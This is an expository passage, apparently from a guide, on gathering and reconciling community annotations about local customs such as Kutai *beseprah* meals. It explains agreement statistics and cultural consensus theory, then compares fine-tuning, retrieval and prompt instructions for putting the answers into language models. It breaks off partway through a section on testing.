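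Running the recall test again would cost about $330 on a model priced at $5 per million tokens, since Ziems and colleagues used about 66 million tokens to test GPT-4o. Interpreting the result would be harder, because they released the answers in 2025. A newer model might list *beseprah* because it has learned more about Borneo or because it was trained on the dataset. To tell which, a project would need some new answers, never posted online, from the same communities. If the model did much better on the published answers than on equally difficult new ones, it was probably trained on the published ones.

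## Combining answers and handling disagreement

Suppose ten Kutai annotators say who eats first at a *beseprah*. Six name the oldest guest, three name the Sultan, and one says that anybody may start. The project has no answer key, because it asked these people in order to find out. The three who named the Sultan may be thinking of the Erau festival, where he eats first. The tenth person may have misread the question, guessed, or described a relaxed family meal. A project should correct a mistake and give little weight to a guess, but it should keep a real difference between places or occasions.

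### What agreement statistics measure

The simplest statistic is the share of questions on which two people give the same answer. It can look impressive when one answer is very common. Two annotators who each say "yes" to 90% of questions will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If these two annotators agree on 86% of the questions, their kappa is only 0.04 ÷ 0.18, or 0.22.

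For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which estimates the share of variation that comes from differences between the items being scored rather than from differences between scorers or random error. When annotators scored a model's answers from 0 to 3, Ziems and colleagues found an ICC of 0.55 in Indonesia and 0.58 in Nigeria, so slightly more than half of the variation came from differences between the answers. They do not specify whether these values describe single scores or averages. If 0.55 describes one person's scores, averaging three people's scores would raise it to about 0.79.

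An ICC of 0.55 shows that the annotators shared some sense of which answers were good. It leaves several things open:

- It concerns the model's answers, so it is no evidence that the 1,107 answers annotators wrote with the tool are correct.
- It does not separate carelessness from local knowledge. A Balinese and an Acehnese annotator could give the same answer a 3 and a 0, and both could be right about their own community.
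- It depends on the range of quality. The Indonesian scores averaged 2.5 out of 3, and when most answers are about equally good, small differences of opinion pull the ICC down.

The labels for these numbers are only conventions. An ICC of 0.55 is "moderate" on the scale in *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function*, but "fair" on the scale in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*.

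A project can learn more by calculating the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) in two ways. One version measures whether scorers put the answers in the same order, and the other measures whether they give the same scores. If the first is clearly higher, some scorers are systematically harsher than others (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019, *Intraclass correlation*). The project can then adjust for the harsh scorers without discarding anyone's work.

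### Cultural consensus theory

An agreement statistic describes the annotators as a whole. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to use the pattern of agreement to estimate both what each person knows and what the group's shared answers are. Their method, cultural consensus theory, rests on three assumptions:

- **Common truth:** each question has one correct answer for everyone in the group.
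- **Independence:** people answer separately, so they agree only because they know the same thing or happen to guess alike.
- **Constant competence:** each person has the same chance of knowing the answer to every question. This chance is the person's competence, and the assumption implies that all the questions are equally difficult.

With yes/no questions, two people both know the answer with a probability equal to the product of their competences, D₁ × D₂. In that case they always agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. If *m* is the share of questions on which they agree, then:

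*m* = D₁D₂ + (1 − D₁D₂) ÷ 2, which rearranges to 2*m* − 1 = D₁D₂

Take three annotators, Ani, Budi and Citra:

| Pair | Agreement (*m*) | Product of competences (2*m* − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ani and Budi | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Ani and Citra | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Budi and Citra | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying Ani's two products and dividing by the remaining one gives the square of her competence: 0.72 × 0.54 ÷ 0.48 = 0.81, so her competence is 0.9. Budi's is 0.72 ÷ 0.9 = 0.8, and Citra's is 0.54 ÷ 0.9 = 0.6. With more people there are more equations than unknowns, so software finds the competences that best fit all the equations.

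Suppose Ani answers "yes" to a question, while Budi and Citra answer "no". A person with competence D is right with probability (1 + D) ÷ 2, because half of the guesses are correct. That gives 0.95 for Ani, 0.9 for Budi and 0.8 for Citra.

- If the true answer is "yes", the chance of these three replies is 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.019.
- If it is "no", the chance is 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036.

If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds for "yes" are 19 to 36, so "no" is about 65% likely. A majority vote would also choose "no" but would not show how uncertain that answer is. If Budi's competence were only 0.6, Ani's "yes" would be more likely, at 54%.

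Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with those from the students' actual scores. The method found the right answer to 39 of the 40 questions. The exception was a statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton, which most students wrongly believed.

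The theory identifies beliefs that people share, but a shared belief about a film can be false. This is less of a problem with norms, because if nearly everyone in Tenggarong believes guests must wait for the elders, that belief is a large part of what makes it a norm.

The method needs only nine people with an average competence of 0.7 to settle at least 95% of yes/no questions with 99% confidence. So few are enough because the theory assumes that each question has a single answer. Estimating how common a custom is can't rely on that assumption, so it takes more people.

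Politeness can make people seem more competent than they are. Two people who know nothing about a subject but say "yes" 80% of the time to be agreeable will give the same answer to 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²), which the formula turns into a competence of 0.6 each. Romney and colleagues suggest measuring agreement by covariance, which removes the effect of such habits. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* used this approach with 392 people. Open questions also help, because people who invent an answer rarely invent the same one. In a version of the general knowledge test, one fill-in-the-blank question was as reliable as about five true-or-false ones.

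### Checking whether a group shares one culture

The assumption of a common truth is the most doubtful for local customs, but a project can test it with factor analysis, which identifies underlying factors that explain the corrected agreement between every pair of people. A factor's eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement pattern it explains. If everyone draws on the same knowledge, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern.

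The usual rule is that the first eigenvalue should be at least three times the second. Everyone should also have a positive score on the first factor, since a negative score means a person tends to contradict the rest. In the general knowledge test, the first two eigenvalues were 13.95 and 2.71, a ratio of about five to one.

Romney and colleagues also analysed what people in a Guatemalan town believed about 27 diseases. On whether each disease was contagious, the first factor explained 69% of the variation and the second 8%, so the group clearly shared a set of beliefs. On whether each disease needed a "hot" or "cold" medicine, the figures were 23% and 20%, and 11 of the 23 people had negative scores. The researchers then analysed the other 12 people separately, in case they formed their own culture, but that group did not show a shared set of beliefs either.

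When a group fails, a project can work through the possible reasons:

1. Look for ambiguous questions or unrelated topics. An annotator may know a lot about weddings and little about farming, so each topic needs its own analysis.
2. Divide people by the details recorded at recruitment, such as town, age or religion, and test each subgroup. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* analysed urban and rural residents separately as well as together.
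3. If the subgroups pass, record an answer for each. If they fail as well, keep the individual answers and do not calculate a shared one.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of a shared set of answers than it seems. For example, suppose ten people from each of two towns all know their own town's customs perfectly, and the towns have the same answer to 36 of 40 questions and opposite answers to the other four. Corrected agreement is 1 within a town and 0.8 between towns, which gives eigenvalues of 18 and 2. The ratio of nine to one easily passes the test, even though the towns share no answer to four of the questions. In this simple case, the ratio would stay above three to one until the towns differed on a quarter of the questions.

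Those four questions may be the ones that a project on local norms is meant to find. Comparing the subgroups' answers question by question is therefore worthwhile even when the answers pass the overall test. *Cultural Theories of Postpartum Bleeding in Matlab, Bangladesh* also examined individual questions after its overall test of 135 people.

### Finding several consensuses

If nobody knows in advance how a group divides, software can look for the divisions. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) extended cultural consensus theory to allow several sets of correct answers. Its model assigns each person to one set and estimates the number of sets from the data.

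The extension can also predict answers to questions that few or no people have answered. Classic consensus theory treats every question separately, so it cannot use answers about weddings to predict answers about engagement parties. Gürkan and Suchow represent each item as an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a neural network so that similar items have similar numbers. The model learns how each group's answers depend on these numbers and uses this to make its predictions. It predicted consensus better than earlier versions in tests on subjects such as risk, healthy food, leadership and humour.

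None of these tests covered the customs of small ethnic groups, for which the embeddings may be less reliable. The networks that produce them were probably trained on little text about the Kutai, and similar occasions can have different rules. For example, a model might infer from ordinary harvest meals that elders also eat first at Erau, and miss the exception for the Sultan. Such predictions are useful for deciding what to ask next, but they should not go into the dataset as members' answers.

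The method also needs many people. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024), Gürkan and Suchow applied a version without embeddings to a survey of 2,105 US adults and found four consensuses, held by 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. A project with 19 annotators could not find four groups reliably. The method assigns each person to a single consensus, but a Javanese Christian may share wedding customs with Javanese Muslims and holiday customs with other Christians.

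### Agreement among language models

Researchers can also use consensus theory to compare agreement among models with agreement among people. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used answers to the World Values Survey from ten countries. They asked ten models, with six prompts each, to answer the same questions as people from each country. For each of 12 topics, they estimated one consensus from the people's answers and another from the models' answers.

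The table shows how often the two consensus answers matched, and how much more of the variation the first factor explained among models than among people. A positive difference means that the models were more united. Each cell gives the five ethnically diverse countries first, then the five less diverse ones:

| Topic | Matching answers | Difference in variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 80%, 88% | +0.23, +0.12 |
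| Science and technology | 36%, 48% | +0.20, +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 44%, 36% | −0.03, −0.31 |

On corruption, the models' answers mostly matched people's but overstated how much people agree, which Pothugunta and Lalor call consensus inflation. On science and technology, the models' answers agreed with each other but often differed from people's. On happiness, the models' answers agreed with each other less than people's did, especially in the less diverse countries.

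The figures are best treated as rough. Five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family, and each model answered six times, so the 60 sets of answers are far from independent. Some of the extra agreement may come from related models behaving alike. The survey also asks for people's own values and feelings, while Romney and colleagues designed the theory for shared beliefs and warned against applying it to personal preferences.

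The study's competence scores are even harder to interpret because Pothugunta and Lalor ignore whether a score on the first factor is positive or negative. A model that consistently contradicted a country's people could therefore look highly competent.

The main lesson for annotation still holds despite these problems. A project that cannot find enough members of a group should not make up the shortfall with models, because agreement among models is weak evidence of agreement in the community.

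### Votes, labels and community review

The main ways of handling disagreement suit different situations:

| Method | Strength | Weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Quick, and removes isolated mistakes | Removes minority customs too | Simple facts within one town or group |
| Keeping every answer with its group label | Preserves differences between groups | Preserves mistakes as well | Customs that vary by place, age or religion |
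| Community review | Can uncover the reason for a disagreement | Slow, and influential members may dominate | Norms, meanings and disputed entries |

Voting across groups can discard local customs, as happened with CulturalBench's questions about Wales. Consensus theory could make this worse. If a pool's only Minangkabau annotator often disagrees with the others, the method could rate that person as less competent and give their answers less weight on every question. A project should therefore combine answers only among people who could plausibly share a custom.

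The majority within a group can also be wrong, as the *Spartacus* question shows. To address this, McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, ask people to give their own answer and predict what others will say. The simplest version of their approach selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose people are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. 60% say "yes", but on average they predicted that 75% would. The rule correctly selects "no" because it received 40% of the answers, more than the predicted 25%. This works because people who know that the capital is Harrisburg also tend to know that many others will say Philadelphia.

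Comparing people's answers with their predictions of others' answers suits factual questions on which a popular misconception conflicts with expert knowledge, such as the origin of a ritual. It is unsuited to choosing between the customs of two villages, since both answers may be right. Predictions are still worth collecting for norms, which depend partly on what members expect of each other. If most people say they would wait for the elders but predict that few others would, the norm may be weaker than the answers alone suggest.

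Community review takes longer, but it can reveal conditions missing from the question. In the Atlanta workshops, members checked the researchers' reading of their stories. A Kutai project could show reviewers the conflicting answers without names and ask when each one applies. The disagreement over who eats first might then become two entries, with invented counts here:

- "At the Erau festival in Kutai Kartanegara, the Sultan eats first. Eight of nine people in Tenggarong agreed."
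- "At other *beseprah*, elders and honoured guests eat first. Seven of nine people in Tenggarong agreed."

If reviewers still disagree, the project can keep both answers with their labels and counts. Reviewers should be able to correct an entry or add one, but not delete another group's account just because they dislike it. Otherwise, supporters of the official ceremony could delete Muara Pahu's objections.

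### Chatbot text, copying and invented customs

All of these methods depend on people answering for themselves, and many do not. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowdworkers to summarise texts. They estimated that 33–46% had used a language model, based on the workers' keystrokes and a program that detects machine-written text. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the share may be lower when people describe their own weddings, but chatbots have since become much better and more widely used.

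More recently, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by chatbots. This is a share of researchers, not of answers, and people worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part. The paper also cites an earlier finding that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using language models for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

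The 44 researchers noticed chatbot text in these ways, among others:

| Sign | Share of the 44 researchers |
|---|---|
| A writing style typical of AI | 64% |
| Unusually fast work | 64% |
| Very fluent or generic answers | 43% |
| High similarity between different workers | 32% |
| Formatting marks left in the text | 32% |
| The worker admitted it | 20% |

Most of these signs require judgement, because a polished answer may come from a good writer and a fast one from someone who knows the subject well. Only five of the 44 used automatic detectors, and Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that no detector is reliable enough to give a conclusive result.

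Pasted answers are especially damaging in consensus theory, which assumes that annotators answer independently. Suppose Dewi knows every answer, while two other annotators paste from a chatbot that gets 74% of yes/no questions right. The two copiers always agree with each other and agree with Dewi 74% of the time. The formula gives each copier a competence of 1 and Dewi 0.48, so the chatbot's answers outweigh Dewi's when they differ. Annotators who copy from each other or from the same website cause the same problem.

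A project that looks for gaps in a model's knowledge is partly protected against annotators who paste in chatbot text. If the text comes from the model being tested, that model can probably produce the same answer again, and the project will discard it as already known. But if the text comes from a stronger chatbot that knows a custom the tested model doesn't, or if a chatbot invents a custom, the answer will look like a discovery.

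Preventing annotators from using chatbots is easier than detecting it. Among researchers who had noticed chatbot text and taken precautions, 68% had warned workers against it and 32% had disabled copying and pasting. Neither measure stops someone from retyping an answer. With a small group of annotators, the project can ask for voice messages instead, which also suits elders who dislike typing. It can then ask who was there, what went wrong and who objected on a particular occasion. Chatbots can make up such details too, so a short live conversation about a few randomly chosen entries is a stronger check.

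The rules should distinguish help with knowledge from help with language. Half of the 120 researchers who answered a question about acceptable uses approved of limited help, most often with editing or grammar. An annotator who knows a ritual well but writes poor Indonesian could reasonably use a chatbot to correct her spelling, as long as she says so and the project keeps her original text. Withholding pay because of a suspicious style alone is unfair. The project can pay for the work, set the doubtful entry aside and ask the annotator about it.

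Invented customs need a different test, because an annotator can make one up without help from a chatbot. The project can give another member only the name of the custom and ask what happens, who takes part and when. *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* notes that consensus analysis assumes people who do not know an answer make one up independently. If they do, two invented descriptions should rarely match in detail. The project can also ask members about a custom it has made up, as it can with models, to identify those who will describe anything they are asked about.

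If the other member has never heard of the custom, the annotator can suggest someone else who has taken part in it. The project can keep the entry in a separate file until somebody confirms the custom.

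## Putting the answers to use in a model

A confirmed entry about who eats first at a *beseprah* helps nobody until a model can use it. A project can train a model on its entries, keep them in a store for retrieval, or write them into the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. The differences matter most when something changes later:

| | Training | Retrieval | Instructions |
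|---|---|---|---|
| How it works | An algorithm adjusts the model's weights | Software finds the entries closest to the question and passes them to the model | The model reads the same text before every conversation |
| What the project needs | Hundreds or thousands of examples, and a model whose weights it can change | Labelled entries and search software | A short text |
| Correcting an entry | Train again | Edit the entry | Edit the text |
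| Withdrawing an entry | Go back to the earlier weights and train without it | Delete it from the store and any copies | Delete the line |
| When a new model replaces the old one | Repeat the training | Keep the store and test it with the new model | Keep the text, but test the wording again |

Retrieval and instructions usually help only the people who use the project's own tool. A Kutai teenager using a commercial chatbot benefits only if its developer trains it on the entries or the chatbot finds them on the web.

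### Training on the answers

For fine-tuning, the project writes each entry as a question and an answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce that answer. One entry can supply several questions, such as who eats first, what a young visitor should do while the oldest guest is still talking, and which meal has this rule. It helps to vary what the questions ask for, because a model that can describe a custom may still fail to name it.

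Preference tuning also needs a worse answer to each question, which can be one of the model's own. A pair might look like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Is it all right to call an older person in China by their first name? |
| Preferred answer | People often find this disrespectful. They usually use a title such as "uncle", "auntie" or "grandpa". |
| Rejected answer | Yes. First names are friendly and suit people of any age. |

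The question and the preferred answer paraphrase an example from *CARE* (Guo, Naous and colleagues, 2025), where the answer scored 9 out of 10. The rejected answer is invented.

A common training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training:

margin = β × [ln(new ÷ old probability of the preferred answer) − ln(new ÷ old probability of the rejected answer)]

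loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^−margin))

Training adjusts the model to lower the loss, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. At the start, the model and the frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer then becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, with β at 0.1, the margin rises to 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the loss falls to 0.63.

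The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers, so a model can lower it by producing the bad answer less often, without learning much from the good one. Pairs therefore suit a model that has already learned a custom but tends to produce a different answer, and are less reliable for teaching it a new custom.

### What the CARE pairs achieved

The CARE dataset has no connection with the CARE Principles for Indigenous data. It contains 3,490 questions, mainly about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, and about 31,700 answers with ratings from native speakers. Nine models wrote most of the answers. Guo and colleagues paired the highest-rated answer to each question with the lowest-rated one and used the pairs to train four small models, separately for each language. GPT-4o then graded the models out of 10 on 150 new questions per culture. The table gives the average scores before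 and after training:

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All 12 averages rose, although Mistral's Japanese score hardly changed. GPT-4o wrote some of the answers in the dataset and also did the grading, so it may have favoured models that had learned to write like it. But its grades correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers, and most of the models also improved on BLEnD, which the training data did not include.

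Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more initial knowledge benefit more. Mistral's results fit that conclusion, but Llama started well behind Gemma and Qwen in every language and gained more than either. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that pairs help little where a model starts with almost no knowledge. For instance, Mistral's score on Chinese cultural entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43.

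Fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written answers, without pairs, worked much worse. It lowered seven of the 12 averages, including Qwen's Chinese score, which dropped from 7.29 to 5.40. Fine-tuning on a general set of instructions did similar damage, so the cultural content was probably not the cause. These models were already finished chatbots, whereas Ziems and colleagues used the base version of Llama, which improved with fine-tuning alone. A project that starts with a finished chatbot should try pairs first.

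A small group like the Kutai may never produce 1,500 pairs, but pairs from neighbouring groups might help make up the shortfall. In one of the study's side experiments, which held the number of pairs constant, Llama did better on the local culture when half the pairs concerned other cultures than when all of them were local. However, the experiment compared whole national or regional cultures. Only 101 of the 3,490 questions concern anything narrower than a country, so the dataset contains little information about local norms.

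### How fine-tuning narrows the answers

Training can raise a model's average accuracy while making it treat everyone alike. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) measured both effects in six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries, then told each model to answer as a particular person, giving details such as country, age, sex, class and education.

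To compare two answers on an ordered scale, they used this formula:

similarity = 1 − (distance between the answers ÷ (number of options − 1))

Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of 0.67. If the options have no order, identical answers score 1 and all others score 0. Alignment is the average similarity, as a percentage, between the model's answers and those of real people. Diversity is 100 minus the average percentage similarity between the model's answers for people from different countries.

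Fine-tuning raised alignment by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but the answers became far more uniform:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 17.5–31.2 | 0.5–10.6 | 37.9 |
| Different options chosen per question | 2.1–2.7 | 1.1–1.7 | 3.6 |
| Answers that match the most common human choice | 39–42% | 46–58% | 50% |

The models did not always choose the majority's answer. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of real respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "not very much" every time. The best single answer would have been "somewhat", which would have scored about 79 by the study's formula if given every time, compared with 74 for "not very much". Alignment also fell for some personas, including a Nigerian one for which a Qwen model's score dropped from 51.5 to 37.6.

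Zhang, Xu and Zhang suggest that fine-tuning compresses cultural information into a small part of the network, though they do not claim to have proved that this is the cause. They have not tested a remedy, but for future work they propose distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, to preserve information about less dominant cultures. They did not test preference tuning, so it is unclear whether the CARE pairs have the same effect.

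Uniform answers are sometimes appropriate. If nearly everyone in Tenggarong waits for the elders, a model should give that answer every time. Uniformity is riskier where members disagree, because a model trained on six examples of one answer and three of another may learn to give only the majority's. It is probably safer to put the disagreement into a single example, such as "Most families wait for the oldest guest, but some let children start."

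### Looking the answers up

Retrieval software turns each entry and the user's question into embeddings, then selects the entries whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. This can work well under good conditions. In *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière, 2026), a small model answered 60% of multiple-choice questions about Latin American culture correctly without help, and 93% when it received the five most relevant passages from Spanish Wikipedia.

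The questions came from the same 5,848 articles that the software searched, so the answer was always there to find. The result is a fair guide to what a model can do with a complete store of information, but it doesn't show how a model would handle customs that nobody has recorded. Poulenard and colleagues note that Wikipedia covers orally transmitted knowledge poorly.

They also tried a knowledge graph, which stores facts in three parts, such as "*beseprah*, takes place in, Tenggarong". This cut the text the model had to read by about two-thirds, and people can easily inspect and update such facts. Accuracy was slightly lower, at 90%, mainly because turning articles into short facts loses detail. This loss could affect norms more than most knowledge. For example, "Elders, eat first at, *beseprah*" leaves out the exception for the Sultan. The best version of the graph also relied on a trained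 link to one particular model. A project would probably have to retrain that link for a new model, which isn't necessary with plain text.

Retrieval often does badly when the answer depends on several documents, according to *Co-creation of AI technology, empowering curators of cultural heritage information* (2026). Answering whether a village elder may start before the Sultan requires both the general rule and the exception, so they belong in one entry. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) applies retrieval to the culture of the Hakka, a minority group, to try to reduce invented answers.

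### A curated store or the open web

A project could let the model search the web instead of a store. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues compared the two using a store of about 468,000 entries, which they assembled from CultureAtlas, CultureBank and two other datasets. On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.3% without help, 62.9% with the best version of the store and 74.2% with web search. On a question about the country's most popular sports team, Gemini without help chose Real Madrid instead of the right answer, "coffee", which is short for the Ethiopian Coffee club. The club is covered on the web but was missing from the store.

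The store was large but had gaps, and the software searched it badly. The software often found an entry about the right country but the wrong situation, or the right situation but the wrong country. Asking the model to discard irrelevant entries helped somewhat. GPT-4o mini, however, did best on BLEnD when it used the store, though the researchers could not test it with web search.

Web search had a serious side effect. In another test, the model had to guess a person's nationality from a single trait, such as being "a fighter", and the right response was to say it was unsure. With search, Gemini chose the stereotyped nationality much more often. The store did not cause a comparable drop in performance, and its best version reduced stereotyping across the three models, even though it contained 6,871 stereotypes. Each of those entries stated that it was a stereotype, which web pages rarely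 do, and this may have made the models less likely to repeat it.

Search remains unreliable for local facts, even with newer models. In *MSQA*, search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by four to five percentage points but did not improve DeepSeek V3.2, which stayed at 18.5%. Some of the facts were in poorly indexed local sources, and models sometimes failed to use what the search found. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

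Web search is especially weak on everyday norms. Guo and colleagues graded the text of Google's top ten results for each of their questions and kept the best score. On Chinese social norms, this score averaged 2.7 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o without search. Native speakers knew the answers to 96% of these questions. Web pages often score low because they don't answer the question directly, but English searches found better material on norms than searches in the local languages. Local people have little reason to write down what everyone around them knows. A store of annotators' answers is likely to add most on these subjects, while the web can supply facts about topics such as football clubs.

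### Writing the answers into the instructions

Instructions are the quickest method to set up and work with almost any model, but length is a constraint. If the 1,107 answers that annotators wrote with Culture Explorer averaged 60 tokens each, including them all would take about 66,000 tokens and, at $5 per million tokens, add 33 cents to the cost of every question. Retrieving only five of them would add 0.15 cents. Instructions therefore suit a few dozen entries at most, or general guidance about how to answer.

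Naming the user's country can help even without adding any facts. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, models usually scored more than ten points higher when the question named the country than when it was asked in the local language without naming the country. The gap reached 68 points for one model in Bengali.

The effect of a fuller instruction is hard to predict. When Guo and colleagues told their four untrained models to answer as a native of the culture, Qwen's Chinese score rose by 0.65 points but Gemma's Arabic score fell by 1.26. The wording therefore needs to be tested again on every new model.

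Naming a culture in a model's instructions also makes its answers more uniform and stereotyped. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reduced this problem by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity instead. The answers became more local but kept their variety. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not give.

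### Knowing a custom and responding with respect

A model that has the right facts about a culture can still give answers that insult its people. To test this, *AdaCultureSafe* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,800 short descriptions of customs in 22 countries. For each one, a model wrote five multiple-choice questions about the facts and five loaded requests that invited an offensive answer. People then reviewed the material, and two models graded how respectful the responses were.

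Three small models answered 81–89% of the factual questions correctly, but their average scores for respect were only 54–60 out of 100. For each model, the correlation between the two scores across descriptions was close to zero (between −0.05 and 0.03).

That finding is weaker than it looks. Each description had five factual questions, so a model could get only six possible knowledge scores. Most scores were near the top, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The loaded requests also measure whether a model resists a hostile user, which is different from being polite to an ordinary one. Still, the low respect scores show that factual knowledge is not enough to make a model respectful.

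Kang and colleagues then used preference tuning, with respectful answers that drew on facts about the custom as the preferred examples and offensive or generic answers as the rejected ones. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score for respect by 12 points, to 67.6. Before training, when a user invited criticism of ancestor worship in Vietnam, the model agreed that people might see it as a "moral failing". Afterwards, it explained the history of the practice and its place in family and community life.

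All the training pairs concerned Chinese customs, yet respect scores rose by 10 to 15 points for every country, and China's gain was about average. Factual accuracy barely changed. The model had apparently learned a general habit of explaining a custom before judging it, which a project could teach with pairs from almost any culture.

This habit could also silence critics within a community. If someone in Muara Pahu objects to parts of *beseprah* and asks for help writing down their objections, a lecture on social harmony would be neither useful nor respectful. The training set should include members' own criticisms, with preferred answers that state them fairly.

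### When only one group follows the norm

A norm specific to one group within a country is hard to handle by any of the three routes. The model has to infer whether the question concerns that group, and it must not treat every member as following the norm.

Models already tend to underestimate the differences between societies. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviour such as flirting or reading a newspaper in various situations. They compared the estimates with a survey of more than 25,000 people. Differences between societies were less than half as large in the models' estimates as in the survey. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter,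 with average correlations of 0.23 to 0.33.

When the question named no society, three of the four models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States. Asking in the local language helped a little, but it could not distinguish countries that share a language. None of the models reproduced the measured difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, in English or in Arabic. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. Their comparison was between countries, and groups within a country are probably harder still, since less text describes them.

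The best evidence that a norm is relevant is a plain statement, such as "I'm going to a harvest meal with my Kutai in-laws." A place name is much weaker evidence. Suppose 60% of the people in Tenggarong are Kutai, 75% of those Kutai follow the norm of waiting for the elders, and nobody else there does. The norm would then apply to only 45% of residents (0.6 × 0.75), so a model that assumed it for everyone who mentions the town would be wrong more often than right.

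In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, even a single word placed before the question, such as the name of a local dish or currency, was often enough to shift the answer toward that culture. But someone who mentions *beseprah* may be a tourist, a Javanese neighbour or a student writing an essay, so a model that guesses the user's background may get it wrong. Models can also infer the background correctly and then ignore it, as the tests with units of measurement showed.

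A better answer includes both the rule and its condition: "At many Kutai meals in Tenggarong, guests wait for the elders. Your hosts can tell you whether their family does." This is useful to both Kutai readers and outsiders, so the model doesn't have to guess who is asking. If the answer depends heavily on the group, as with inheritance, the model should ask which one applies.

Each route needs its own safeguard to produce answers like this:

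- **Retrieval:** the software should filter entries by group and place before it compares their meaning with the question. If the user names only Indonesia, it should return entries from several groups, so that the model does not present one group's custom as the national one.
- **Training:** some pairs should contain a rejected answer with the right custom but the wrong group, such as the Sultan's precedence at a Javanese *slametan*. Others should reject a claim that all Kutai do something when only seven of nine annotators reported it.
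- **Instructions:** a short rule can tell the model not to infer ethnicity or religion from a name, a language or a dish.

These safeguards follow from the errors in the studies, but nobody seems to have tested them on groups as small as the Kutai. They also depend on detailed labels, because software can't recover the town or family occasion behind an entry labelled only "Indonesian".

### Choosing a route

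| Kind of knowledge | Most suitable route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Names, dishes, places and dates | Retrieval, with web search for well-documented items | There are too many for instructions, and they are easy to correct |
| A norm with conditions or exceptions | Retrieval of the whole entry | The model receives the exception together with the rule |
| A few rules that matter in most conversations | Instructions | The model always sees them |
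| Tone, level of detail, asking which group is meant | Preference tuning | The habit applies to every topic |
| Command of the local language | Training on text in that language | A model cannot use an entry that it reads badly |
| Meanings and disputed customs | Retrieval of members' own words, including those who disagree | A trained model may keep only the majority's view |
| Anything that a member may want to withdraw | Retrieval or instructions | The project can delete it without retraining |

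A project with little money can start by putting its twenty most useful entries in the model's instructions and move to retrieval when the list becomes too long. Training is worth the expense if the model still answers badly with the right entry in its prompt, or if a company is willing to train a widely used model on the data. In either case, the project should keep the original entries because it will need them for the next model.

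## Testing whether the gap has closed

Once the annotators' answers are in use, the simplest test is to ask the model again the questions it got wrong at the start. This proves little if those questions were in the training data, because a model can repeat a sentence about who eats first at a *beseprah* and still give a visitor bad advice about when to start eating. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so some of the original mistakes would disappear without any training.

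### Designing a before-and-after test

The project should set its test questions aside before it writes any training examples, and it should put all entries about the same custom in either the training set or the test set. If five annotators describe the same wedding gift and four of their entries go into training, a question based on the fifth is not new to the model. It also helps if the test questions and training examples are written by different people. Otherwise the model may learn one annotator's account and then score well against it.

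Four sets of questions are useful:

| Questions about | What they test |
|---|---|
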